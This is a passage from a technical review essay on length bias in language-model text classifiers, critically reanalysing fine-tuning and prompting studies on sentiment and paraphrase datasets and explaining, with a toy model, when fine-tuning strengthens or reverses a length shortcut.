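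A difference of two tokens matters more on HANS than it would among reviews, because HANS inputs are short and similar in length. HANS pairs also come from sentence templates, so pairs of similar length may share a structure. A model that copied the label of the most similar example would produce the same pattern without responding to length itself. Schoch and Ji changed which examples the models received but never changed the length of a test text, so they demonstrated length bias but not length reliance.

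The experiment shows that a prompt can add a length bias when its examples differ in length between classes. It does not show which label a base model favours for short texts before it receives such examples. A prompt with no examples, or with examples of similar length in both classes, is therefore better for measuring the model's existing preference.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Schoch and Ji chose the 200 fine-tuning examples the same way, with 100 short ones from one class and 100 long ones from the other. The fine-tuned models again did worse on texts whose length did not match their class.

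The results do not show whether fine-tuning or prompting produces the stronger bias, because fine-tuning used more than 12 times as many examples but less extreme ones. WNLI has only 635 training examples, so 100 from each class would be nearly a third of that class.

Schoch and Ji tested whether examples in a prompt could correct a length bias introduced by fine-tuning. They added 16 examples to the prompts for the biased versions of Llama 3 and GPT-Neo. In one condition, the examples had the opposite skew, so if the model had been fine-tuned on short paraphrases, the prompt contained long ones. In the other, they chose the examples at random.

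Random examples counteracted the bias, and examples with the opposite skew reversed it. The lengths of the examples, or something closely tied to them, must therefore have mattered, because a reminder of the task alone would not have reversed the bias.

Random selection works only if texts in the different classes have similar lengths in the source dataset. If length correlates strongly with class, randomly selected examples would tend to reproduce that correlation. Schoch and Ji recommend selecting examples more carefully in that case.

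Surprisingly, 16 examples in a prompt could outweigh 200 used for fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji suggest that the models may have learned the tasks during pretraining and that the examples bring out this knowledge, but they say this needs further study. The fine-tuning set was also small. Krishna and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each dataset, and a bias learned from that much data may be harder to override with a prompt.

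## How fine-tuning on one dataset changes length bias on another

Schoch and Ji tested their fine-tuned models only on other texts from the dataset that supplied the training examples. In practice, a model tuned on one shop's reviews may have to classify another shop's reviews, or film reviews. Krishna and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have studied how length bias changes across datasets like this with sentiment and paraphrase data, and nobody seems to have replicated their study.

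They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine source datasets, training a rank-64 LoRA on 10,000 randomly chosen examples from each. The sources were Flipkart, five-star Amazon, IMDB, PAWS, MultiNLI, passages labelled toxic or non-toxic (Pile), maths problems with worked solutions (MetaMath), arithmetic with large numbers (Goat) and programming tasks (Magicoder). They then tested the fine-tuned models and the untuned base model on all the target datasets, generally with 2,000 examples from each.

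The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the targets. The last row, added for comparison, is calculated from the share of the largest class in each dataset.

| Fine-tuned on | PAWS | Flipkart | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 46.30 | 63.55 | 31.80 | 51.45 |
| MetaMath | 44.55 | 46.10 | 21.60 | 49.65 |
| Goat | 44.55 | 57.85 | 25.45 | 53.00 |
| Magicoder | 45.70 | 70.90 | 28.10 | 51.15 |
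| PAWS | 70.05 | 12.10 | 21.85 | 46.80 |
| MultiNLI | 57.65 | 5.85 | 37.70 | 53.50 |
| Pile (toxicity) | 56.35 | 83.90 | 32.80 | 51.00 |
| Flipkart | 55.55 | 92.65 | 38.70 | 77.15 |
| Amazon | 55.45 | 39.95 | 61.25 | 69.05 |
| IMDB | 55.40 | 85.55 | 31.40 | 91.45 |
| *Best constant predictor* | *about 55* | *about 81* | *20* | *50* |

On each target dataset, the model tuned on that dataset scored highest, but tuning on one sentiment dataset did not always improve accuracy on another. The Amazon model classified only 39.95% of the Flipkart reviews correctly, far fewer than the base model, while the model trained to detect toxicity classified 83.90% correctly.

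Some of the lowest scores probably come from models reusing labels from their training. The MultiNLI model scored 5.85% on Flipkart, where 4.9% of the reviews are neutral. "Neutral" is also one of MultiNLI's three labels, so the model may have labeled nearly every review neutral, which could explain the low score without any length bias.

The base model's scores are also low, but they probably understate how well it can recognise sentiment. Krishna and colleagues also tested a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model with a few labelled reviews in its prompt. With two reviews, it scored 74.85% on IMDB, close to the 77.15% of the larger model fine-tuned on Flipkart. With three, it scored 90.95% on Flipkart. Much of the gain from fine-tuning on another sentiment dataset may therefore come from learning what kind of answer to give.

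### The claims about length

The paper mostly discusses the length of answers. For example, a model fine-tuned on the programming dataset Magicoder solved 19.18% of a set of school maths problems, but one fine-tuned on the maths dataset Goat solved only 13.42%. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because programming solutions are about as long as solutions to the school problems, while Goat's are much shorter. This effect hardly matters in classification, where the answer is only a few tokens long.

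The paper reports that the base model tended to treat shorter IMDB reviews as positive. On PAWS it was "biased towards shorter sentences", and the Flipkart and Magicoder models inherited this bias. The models tuned on PAWS and Pile showed different length biases on IMDB. The Flipkart model may have learned to treat long reviews as negative, which it then did on IMDB. The paper concludes from these cases that fine-tuning can reinforce or alter a base model's length bias, depending on how long the texts of each class are in the training data.

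The evidence for the first three claims is a set of smooth curves showing the lengths of each model's true and false positives and negatives. Krishna and colleagues give no average lengths and no estimate of how strongly the answers depend on length. They report one training run per model, and they did not change the length of any text to see whether the answer changed. So the curves could at best show length bias, not length reliance.

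The text on PAWS is also hard to follow. It refers readers to a figure that contains only IMDB results, but the PAWS plots are in the previous figure. It does not explain what a bias towards shorter sentences means for paraphrases. This could mean that the model tended to label short pairs as paraphrases, or that it classified short pairs more accurately than long ones.

The claim about IMDB is clearer, but it concerns a model that was right 51.45% of the time. A model that called every short review positive and every long one negative would score about the same, because the two classes are similar in length. A strong length bias could therefore explain the low score, but so could random guessing or always giving the same label.

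The plots include the false-positive and true-negative curves needed to tell these apart, but they don't show how many reviews are behind each curve. A curve drawn from 20 reviews can look as smooth as one drawn from 900. It is also unclear how Krishna and colleagues plotted answers that named neither label, which a base model given no examples is likely to produce. The same problems affect the claim about the PAWS and Pile models, which scored 46.80% and 51.00% on IMDB.

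### Constant answers on PAWS

The PAWS scores of 44.55% (MetaMath and Goat) and 55.45% (Amazon) add up to 100%, which suggests that each of these models gave one label to every pair. The one-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt also scored 55.45%.

The MetaMath and Goat models probably answered "paraphrase" for every PAWS pair, and the Amazon model probably answered "not a paraphrase" for every pair. Krishna and colleagues do not report how often each model gave each answer, but the label shares support this inference. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) reports that 44.2% of the 8,000 test pairs in the Wikipedia part of PAWS are paraphrases. A random sample of 2,000 should then contain about 884 paraphrases, give or take 20 or so. A score of 44.55% means 891 correct answers, which is about what a model would get by always answering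 "paraphrase".

The other scores are also close to what a model could get without comparing the meanings of the two sentences. If a model answers "paraphrase" for a share *p* of the pairs, regardless of their meaning, its expected accuracy is

0.4455*p* + 0.5545(1 − *p*),

which always lies between 44.55% and 55.45%. The base model's 46.30% corresponds to answering "paraphrase" 84% of the time, and the Magicoder model's 45.70% to 89%. The IMDB model's 55.40% corresponds to less than 1%. The Flipkart model got two pairs more than a constant "not a paraphrase" would have. Only the model tuned on PAWS itself clearly did better than this range, with a modest lead for the MultiNLI model.

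If the models did answer this way, it is hard to see what the Flipkart and Magicoder models inherited from the base model. The Flipkart model would have called almost no pair a paraphrase and the Magicoder model nearly every pair, so they would have disagreed on most of the test. Their length plots could still look alike, because the plots for a model that gives every pair the same answer show only the lengths in the dataset.

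The Flipkart model's accuracy of 55.55% has more than one possible explanation. The model would also have scored 55.55% if it had answered "paraphrase" 200 times and been right 101 times, and those 200 pairs could have been unusually short. Counting each model's answers would be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The constant answers may also affect the paper's main method. Krishna and colleagues used principal component analysis to group tests on which the same models tend to do well. One group contained the three sentiment datasets, the toxicity dataset and PAWS, which they note is an exception in a mostly sentiment group. Excluding the model tuned on PAWS, models tuned on classification mostly score 55 to 58% on PAWS, while the rest mostly score 44 to 47%. PAWS may be in this group because of which label the models favoured, rather than because recognising paraphrases is much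 like recognising sentiment.

### From Flipkart to IMDB

The best evidence that length bias transfers from one dataset to another comes from an experiment on class balance. Negative reviews are a small minority in the Flipkart data, so Krishna and colleagues made a second version in which half the reviews are negative, and fine-tuned another model on it. That model scored 57.80% on IMDB, even though half the reviews there are also negative. The model tuned on the natural mix scored 77.15%.

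Both models labeled too many IMDB reviews negative, especially the one tuned on balanced data, which misclassified 844 of 2,000 reviews. If all 844 were positive reviews, it labeled about 92% of the 2,000 negative, compared with at most 73% for the model tuned on the natural mix. Krishna and colleagues write that this "might be linked" to the model learning that long reviews are negative, because Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones, while IMDB's review lengths are more uniform.

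Balancing the classes can strengthen a length rule because it changes how length relates to the label, even if the reviews in each class stay the same length. Suppose 40% of negative reviews and 20% of positive ones are long. In the natural mix, 1,000 reviews include 812 positive and 139 negative ones, so about 162 long reviews are positive and 56 are negative. A model should therefore predict "positive" for a long review. In the balanced version, two thirds of the long reviews are negative, so it should predict "negative". If most IMDB reviews are long by Flipkart's standards, a model with this rule would label most of them negative. This explanation is coherent and accounts for the difference between the two models.

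However, balancing does the same for every other sign of a negative review, and it makes "negative" more likely even when there is no sign at all. The natural mix has 5.8 positive reviews for each negative one, and the balanced version has one. A model that fully adjusted to this difference would lower its log-odds for "positive" by log 5.8, or about 1.8, for every review, whatever its length. A review that the model trained on the natural mix rated 80% likely to be positive would then be classified as negative. So the balanced model should give more negative answers than the other one even if neither had learned anything about length.

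This does not explain why the balanced model leaned so heavily towards "negative" on a dataset with equal classes. Something about film reviews must have led a model trained on product reviews to label them negative. It could have been their length or their content, since reviewers often describe murders and divorces in films they enjoyed, and many criticise a film they recommend overall. The positive Flipkart reviews would have taught the model little about either. If this explanation is right, training on the natural mix helped because it gave the model a strong preference for "positive" that happened to offset the error.

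Length can also affect accuracy without being linked to a label. Amplayo, Lim and Hwang (2019), in *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification*, studied sites that collect short and long reviews separately, and found that classifiers trained on one kind lost accuracy on the other. BERT reduced the loss only slightly. Long reviews give more context and express more than short ones, so a model trained on short reviews may be bad at finding the verdict in a long one. If it tends to predict "negative" when its confidence is low, it would make the same errors as a model that had learned to associate long reviews with the negative label.

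It is also unclear how Krishna and colleagues handled neutral reviews. They write that they raised the share of negative reviews from around 20%, but their description of the data gives 13.9%. Counting neutral reviews as negative would bring the share to 18.8%, which is close to 20%. If they also merged the two classes for training, the balanced model learned to label neutral reviews negative, and that alone could have made it more likely to label IMDB reviews negative.

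Mismatched labels are another possible cause. In the paper's plots, 0 means positive on Flipkart but negative on IMDB, and one caption refers to a balanced Flipkart model as "Numeric". If the model had learned to answer in digits, it would have labelled a positive film review "0", which counts as negative on IMDB. It cannot have done this consistently, or its accuracy would have been far below 50%, but the mismatch could explain some of the errors.

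Krishna and colleagues could test the length explanation with the predictions they already have. If the balanced model had learned to associate length with negative sentiment, it should have misclassified long positive reviews more often than short ones. Fine-tuning a third model on Flipkart data with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, matched for length, would be a stronger test. If that model still classified most IMDB reviews as negative, length could not be the main reason.

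### Differences between runs

The 19-point gap between the two Flipkart models is too large to be explained by which 2,000 reviews were in the test set, but it could still be due to random variation between training runs, because each model was trained only once.

One reason to worry about this is that the paper reports different scores for what should be the same Amazon model. In the main results, the model scores 69.05% on IMDB, 39.95% on Flipkart and 12.97% on the school maths problems. In a later table, it scores 48.65%, 15.85% and 3.34%. Krishna and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they may have trained the model for less time or prompted it differently. The two IMDB scores differ by about 20 points, slightly more than the change from balancing the Flipkart data.

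The later table comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. A model trained on mislabelled Amazon reviews scored 48.80% on IMDB, about the same as the 48.65% scored by a model trained on correct labels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that models can learn from the structure of the data even when the labels are wrong. But both scores are slightly below what a constant predictor would get, so neither model showed any sign of having learned something useful for IMDB.

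The toxicity results contain a similar discrepancy. The model tuned on the natural Flipkart mix scores 49.10% on Pile in one table and 39.10% in another. The paper compares the lower figure with the balanced model's 50.05% to argue that balancing helps on toxicity. If the higher figure is right, balancing raised the score by less than one point.

Research on other tasks shows how much such effects can vary. Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, fine-tuned LoRAs on general instructions and compared the gains in solving numerical problems and in following checkable instructions. In the most striking case, the share of numerical problems solved rose from 13.3% to 63.2%, while the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed completely fell from 25.0% to 14.3%. Over five runs with one base model, the numerical gain was on average 51 percentage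 points larger than the instruction-following gain, with a spread of 18 points. With a different base model and different LoRA settings, it was 4 points smaller.

Some of that spread may come from the test, since the instruction-following scores Zou reports are consistent with a test of only 28 prompts. But the effect went in the same direction in all five runs.

The results of Krishna and colleagues still support the conclusion that fine-tuning on one dataset can change which label a model prefers on another. The evidence is in the PAWS and Flipkart scores and does not depend on the length plots or on small differences. It is plausible that a length bias transfers in the same way, and the Flipkart model is a reasonable candidate, but the study does not separate length from other differences between the datasets.

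### Other studies of transfer

Haroon tested fake news classifiers in both directions between pairs of datasets, which gives some idea of whether length differences in the training data cause failures. The model trained on the Urdu corpus with much longer fake articles labeled nearly everything in the other corpus fake. The model trained on the other corpus, where real and fake articles have similar lengths, classified 77.3% of articles correctly in the reverse test. Haroon concludes that equal lengths forced this model to learn from the content.

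The English results do not fit so well. In the ISOT dataset, fake articles average 429 words and real ones 395, yet a model trained on it scored only 50.1% on another dataset, WELFake. All the real articles in ISOT are from the news agency Reuters, so the model may have learned to recognise Reuters. A model trained on WELFake also scored only 50.0% on ISOT. Haroon partly blames length for this, because fake articles in WELFake average 893 words and real ones 679. But the models process only the first 256 tokens, and the average WELFake article has 1,127, so most articles in both classes would have reached the model at the same length.

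Haroon also argues that the Urdu failure was too extreme for anything but a length rule, because the macro F1 score was 0.005 and an ordinary failure would give about 0.5. But macro F1 averages a score for each class, so a model that always gives one answer on evenly split data should get about 0.33. The 0.005 looks like the score for real articles alone. It would result if 17 of the 38 articles that the model labeled real were in fact real, which also fits the reported accuracy of 50.1%. The score therefore shows that the model nearly always gave the same answer, but not that length was the reason.

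The result for irony is even less certain. Haroon reports in one place that the model trained on tweets gave nearly all forum posts the same label in several runs, but says elsewhere that a technical error prevented the experiment from being completed.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) controls for length more directly. It compares detectors of machine-written text on two collections of answers to questions, and tests each detector on the collection it was not trained on. Machine answers are usually longer than human ones, so the researchers first matched the lengths of the two classes. If a detector still transfers well, a difference in length between the classes cannot be the reason, although the experiment does not measure how much that difference would have mattered.

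*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures this for a different kind of classifier. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to distinguish plausible descriptions of research methods from specious ones. The specious ones were shorter in all three subject areas. A probe that used only length had an AUC of 0.81, meaning it correctly ranked a random pair of one plausible and one specious description 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained the full probe on one subject and tested it on another, the average AUC was 0.92. Removing the part of the activity that varied with length lowered the average to 0.79.

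Removing length eliminated nearly a third of the probe's advantage over guessing. The true contribution of length could be smaller, because removing it also removes any content correlated with it, or somewhat larger, because the method removes only a linear trace of length. The experiment did not test fine-tuning, but a similar check on Llama 3.2 would show how much of the Flipkart model's behaviour on IMDB correlates with length.

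Changing the lengths of the training texts is a better test of what a model learned from length. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) did this for detectors of machine-written text in Kazakh. A detector trained on the original data wrongly flagged 26.9% of human texts that were 50 words long. When the researchers shortened some of the training texts to make brevity a weaker cue, the rate fell to 13.2%. Length in the training data evidently contributed to the false alarms, though the detector may also have improved because it had more short texts to learn from.

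In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created a shortcut to see whether it would affect other subject areas. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 facts, such as which country a city is in or who directed a film. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then tested the models on the same kinds of facts with the patterns swapped between subject areas.

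The models completed 92 to 94% of the facts correctly with the original patterns and 40 to 51% with the exchanged ones. They also did well when the researchers kept a pattern but replaced words with their opposites, so that the sentence no longer stated the fact. The model with 13 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as the one with one billion. Since Shaib and colleagues controlled which patterns went with which facts, the results are good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a decoder a superficial link that lowers its accuracy elsewhere. Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment on length, fine-tuning on one review dataset and testing on another.

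## Why fine-tuning strengthens, reverses or preserves a length bias

Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions disagree with the labels. Its effect on a length bias therefore depends on both the text lengths in the source dataset and what the model already predicts for short and long texts. A three-parameter model with invented numbers can illustrate this, but it does not describe what happens inside Llama.

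### A model with three parameters

The model's score for "positive" is

*s* = *a*·*z* + *b*·*x* + *c*.

Here *z* is the sentiment of the wording, +1 if a review reads as positive and −1 if it reads as negative. The length term *x* is the base-2 logarithm of the review's length divided by a typical length of 60 words, so a 30-word review has *x* = −1 and a 120-word review has *x* = +1. The score *s* is a log-odds, so the predicted probability of "positive" is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

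Suppose the base model has *a* = 2, *b* = −0.5 and *c* = 0. Because *b* is negative, the model leans towards "positive" for short reviews. It gives a review with positive wording a 92% chance of being positive if the review is short, and 82% if it is long.

The usual training loss, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With *y* = 1 for a positive review and *y* = 0 for a negative one, it is −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*). Its derivative with respect to the score is *p* − *y*, and raising *b* by one raises the score by *x*, so the derivative with respect to *b* is (*p* − *y*)·*x*. Training moves *b* in the opposite direction:

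change in *b* = learning rate × average of (*y* − *p*)·*x*.

If short reviews turn out to be positive more often than the model predicted, *b* falls. If long reviews do, *b* rises.

### Three source datasets

Each of the three datasets below has equal numbers of four kinds of review. A review's wording sometimes doesn't match its label, for example when the reviewer is sarcastic. The table compares the base model's predictions with the share of reviews that are positive.

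| Wording and length | Base model predicts | Short texts favoured | Long texts favoured | Length uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, short | 92% | 95% | 82% | 88% |
| Positive, long | 82% | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| Negative, short | 18% | 27% | 8% | 12% |
| Negative, long | 8% | 5% | 18% | 12% |

With a learning rate of 1, and all three parameters free to change, *b* develops as follows.

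| | Short texts favoured | Long texts favoured | Length uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* before training | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Change in the first step | −0.06 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| *b* after 10 steps | −0.82 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| *b* after very long training | −1.00 | +0.50 | 0 |

When the fine-tuning data favours short texts more than the model does, the bias grows. When the data favours long texts, the bias reverses, but only if training lasts long enough. After five steps *b* is still −0.07, and a researcher who stopped there might wrongly conclude from the nearly unbiased model that the data contained no length cue. When length is uninformative, *b* moves towards zero, with a third of the original bias left after ten steps, and then stays there because nothing in the data pushes it further.

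Training on a dataset in which short texts are more often positive can still weaken the bias. This would happen if the true value of *b* in the source were −0.25. Short reviews would then be positive more often than long ones with the same wording, but by less than the model predicts.

The overall length correlation can be even more misleading. Suppose length doesn't help predict sentiment once the wording is known, but 70% of the short reviews have positive wording and only 30% of the long ones do. About 65% of the short reviews are then positive, and 35% of the long ones. The first step still raises *b* by 0.05, towards zero, because the wording already accounts for the difference.

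That holds only if the model already uses the wording. If *a* starts at zero, the first step on the same data changes *b* by −0.03, because length partly stands in for the wording. The length bias grows at first and shrinks only once *a* has increased. A short fine-tuning run could therefore strengthen a length bias that a longer run on the same data would have removed.

### Source datasets that leave the bias alone

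Some source datasets hardly change *b*. If all the reviews have 60 words, *x* is zero for each of them and *b* cannot change, whatever the labels. *b* also cannot change if the source contains no sentiment labels. When a model is fine-tuned on arithmetic, for example, none of its errors come from choosing between "positive" and "negative", so none of the corrections change *b*. In a real network, though, the same parameters serve many tasks, so training on arithmetic could change the length bias as a side effect.

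A model may also keep its bias if the source dataset is easy to classify. If *a* is 6 and wording predicts the label 99.8% of the time, the first step on data where length is uninformative is about forty times smaller than before. The bias does no visible harm on such reviews, but when the wording is ambiguous (*z* = 0), the model still gives "positive" a probability of 62% for a short review and 38% for a long one. The model could therefore look unbiased on the source dataset but biased on a target dataset with more mixed reviews, such as a film review dataset.

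The published results on length fit these cases only loosely. Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones, which matches the base model's preference on IMDB, so the surplus of negative answers from the balanced Flipkart model could be a strengthened bias. Schoch and Ji produced the clearest reversal, but they used examples in the prompt rather than fine-tuning. RoBERTa showed almost no sign of length bias after training on all the Amazon reviews, but nobody had measured its bias beforehand. No published experiment appears to have measured a model's length bias before and after fine-tuning on data of each kind.

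### Whether fine-tuning overrides a pretrained bias

Researchers have run such before-and-after tests on other biases. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained an image model to distinguish men from women in photos of celebrities. They then fine-tuned it on 1,024 photos to recognise one of 11 attributes, such as earrings or blond hair. For comparison, they fine-tuned three models pretrained on less gendered tasks, such as recognising hats. They measured how much more often each model wrongly detected the attribute in one gender than in the other.

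The model pretrained on gender was more biased than the comparison models for four of the 11 attributes. The effect of pretraining disappeared after about 512 photos for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The effect tended to be larger when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data also made a large difference. In one test set, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. When the fine-tuning data had the same share, MoCo, a widely used pretrained model, had a false positive rate 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the share of women to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85.

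The three-parameter model would predict all this, but the sample sizes cannot be applied to reviews. Krishna and colleagues' 10,000 examples per dataset may or may not be enough to override a length bias in Llama. The training method also differs. Wang and Russakovsky let every layer change, and they suggest that an earlier study found more persistent biases because it froze some layers. LoRA could fall between these two methods, because its added matrices still change what the adapted layers compute.

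In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) fine-tuned BERT to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments. In some runs, they added noise to BERT's word embeddings or replaced all its parameters with random ones before fine-tuning. They report that the fine-tuned classifiers' biases stayed mostly the same, which suggests that those biases came largely from the fine-tuning data.

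They also used a regression to compare two possible sources of gender bias: BERT's association between an occupation and "she" before fine-tuning, and the share of women in that occupation in the fine-tuning data. The share of women had the larger coefficient. This is weak evidence that it matters more, because the size of a coefficient depends on the units, and they measured the association in log-probabilities and the share as a fraction.

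Balancing the fine-tuning data so that each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies left the bias unchanged, but removing the 75 words closest in meaning to "he" and "she" reduced it in every occupation. According to the abstract, "even slight changes to co-occurrence rates" have a significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that balancing didn't help.

Baksi and colleagues also deleted comments that mentioned identity terms such as "gay". This reduced the bias against those terms only when they deleted all such comments and BERT had not been pretrained. They suggest that pretrained BERT had already learned to associate the terms with abuse. If so, the association remained because the fine-tuning data contained no examples that contradicted it.

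Unlike an identity term, length is a feature of every text, so fine-tuning on reviews of varied lengths will nearly always give the model some correction for a length bias in sentiment. The bias is more likely to survive if the source reviews are all short and the target reviews are long, since the model then gets no correction at the lengths where it will be used.

### When a model prefers a surface feature

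The small model has one parameter for sentiment and one for length, and the two are equally easy to adjust. In a real network, some features are much easier to learn than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments with images in which two features predicted the label equally well. Models usually came to rely on whichever feature was easier to decode from their activations before training. In some cases they relied on an easy feature over a harder one that predicted the label better.

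Similarly, according to Si and colleagues, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) showed that pretrained language models tend to rely on the more "extractable" feature. To measure extractability, one trains a probe to detect the feature and calculates how many bits it takes to transmit the answers with the probe's help. Fewer bits mean that the feature is easier to extract.

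Length should do well on this measure, since Jiang and colleagues could read it from BERT's internal representations even before fine-tuning. But Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa had little preference for length when it competed with grammar. Most of their models, including some with much less pretraining than the standard RoBERTa, chose the grammatical rule over the length rule even without counterexamples. But they strongly preferred a rule about whether the sentence was in title case, so the averages over all the superficial rules don't show how much the results differed between rules.

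This seems to conflict with the Amazon experiment, in which RoBERTa relied entirely on length. A theory from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, may explain the difference. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, where

total cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × average bits to correct its prediction for one label,

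and *N* is the number of training examples. A simple but inaccurate rule is cheapest when *N* is small. A complicated but accurate one becomes cheaper as *N* grows.

In the unfiltered Amazon reviews, a rule that uses only length is right at most 54% of the time, so correcting its errors takes about 0.995 bits per label. A rule that uses the wording and is right 95% of the time needs about 0.286 bits per label. If we assume, for illustration, that the wording rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its total of description and corrections would become the smaller of the two after about 1,400 reviews. In the fully separated reviews, the length rule makes no errors, so its total would stay smaller however many reviews there were.

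Pretraining matters because how much information it takes to describe a rule depends on what the learner already knows. For a model pretrained on millions of opinions, sentiment may be a very simple rule, perhaps simpler than a cut-off at 92 tokens. Such a model could use sentiment when it has few examples and switch to length when it has many, if length fits the labels slightly better. This would reconcile the Amazon result with GPT-3's strong tendency to use sentiment after 16 examples, although GPT-3 is a different model and its examples were in a prompt.

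Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was below or above five, and could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. The features it used changed with the amount of data roughly as the theory predicted. With more data, it first switched from colour to shape. With enough data, it could also learn a more complicated rule based on the watermarks. These differed between sources of images, so the rule would fail on a new source.

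More data could either weaken or strengthen a model's reliance on length. If wording predicts the labels better than length does, the model should rely less on a simple rule such as "long means negative" as the data grow. But a model trained on a large mixture of film and product reviews might learn to recognise which site a review came from and apply that site's length rule. Adding data would then increase its reliance on length, though in a less obvious form. Nobody appears to have tested this with text.

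The evidence in the training examples can matter more than a description of the task. Si and colleagues tried to make base GPT-3 classify natural language inference examples by whether the hypothesis was longer or shorter than the premise. At first, about half of its answers followed length. Using label words like "long" and "short", giving an instruction, or explaining each example each lowered that share by one or two points. Replacing half of the 16 examples with ones whose labels fitted only length raised it by 14.4 points.

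### Predicting which feature wins

A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small decoder, more systematically measured the competition between 37 features of a text, such as its language, its tone and whether it contained a lie. For each pair of features, the researchers fine-tuned the model on data in which both predicted the label perfectly, for example Spanish computer code in one class and English prose in the other. They then tested it on the opposite pairings, in this example English code and Spanish prose, to find out which feature it had learned.

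Each feature has an estimated strength, like a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts how decisively one feature will win. Strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winner in 92.4% of held-out pairs. Features that affect the whole text, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying and flattery were among the weakest.

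Length was not one of the 37 features. The researchers treated it as a possible confounder and matched the lengths of the test texts, but not the training texts. Length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, close to chance, so it probably does not explain the ranking. This result is weak evidence of how strong length would be if it predicted the label perfectly. Length affects the whole text, like the strongest features, but it has no particular word or spelling that a model could recognise.

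When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer for every input. Repeating the training also sometimes changed which feature the model learned. If length and sentiment were about equally strong in a dataset, a single training run would be a poor guide to which one the model usually learns. The constant answers on PAWS in Krishna and colleagues' results might have a similar cause, but this is only a guess because those models were trained on other tasks.

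The results are somewhat uncertain because AI systems did most of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The main researcher gave the overall story around an 80% chance of being right, and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

### Differences between training methods

Preference tuning trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In the Qwen3 experiments, when one feature was clearly stronger, preference tuning generally led the model to rely on the same feature as ordinary fine-tuning did.

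Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, does not avoid the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies Lovering and colleagues' measure to GPT-2 and finds that the training favoured features that were easier to extract. On its sentiment tasks, the shortcut took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits to extract as the intended feature, so the tests included shortcuts that were easier to extract than the intended feature and others that were harder.

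Another choice is between discriminative classifiers, which estimate the probability of each label given the text, and generative classifiers, which estimate the probability of the text given each label and pick the label that makes the text most probable. Some researchers have argued that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts because they have to account for the whole input.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, found the opposite. They had a language model rewrite film-review sentences so that 90% of the positive ones were in youth slang and 90% of the negative ones in Shakespearean English. BERT, as a discriminative classifier, and GPT-2, as a generative one, both reached about 90% accuracy overall. On the group of test sentences where each model did worst, BERT was right about 27% of the time and GPT-2 almost never.

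BERT and GPT-2 differ in many other ways, so Kasa and colleagues also compared two tiny networks of nearly equal size on artificial data. The generative one again did worse in its hardest group. A compromise is to train GPT-2 on the text followed by the label, then have it predict only the label. On toxic comments, large models trained from scratch this way scored 54.0% in their hardest group, compared with 42.2% for BERT and 36.7% for the generative GPT-2. With pretrained models, however, BERT scored 44.8% and the compromise 40.6%.

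Llama 3.2 fine-tuned to write a label after a review is closest to this compromise. A purely generative classifier would also have a problem with length, because it adds up a log-probability for every token. If its log-probabilities are 0.01 higher per token for one class, the difference reaches 2 over 200 tokens, enough to move that class's probability from 50% to 88%. Kasa and colleagues did not test length or LoRA, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

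The outcome also depends on how far training can change the pretrained model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that "book" appeared only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods that restrict changes to the model. The last column gives accuracy on reviews that contain at least one of these words but do not consistently follow the planted pattern.

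| Training method | Accuracy with the planted pattern | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Training only the output layer | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalising changes in the model's token representations | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalising changes in its parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Training only added prompt vectors and the output layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unselected reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

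Ordinary fine-tuning changed the words most similar to "movie" in RoBERTa's representations from "film" and "picture" to words like "disappointing" and "flawed". Restricting the changes fine-tuning could make to the model largely prevented this, with little loss of accuracy on the planted pattern except when only the output layer could change.

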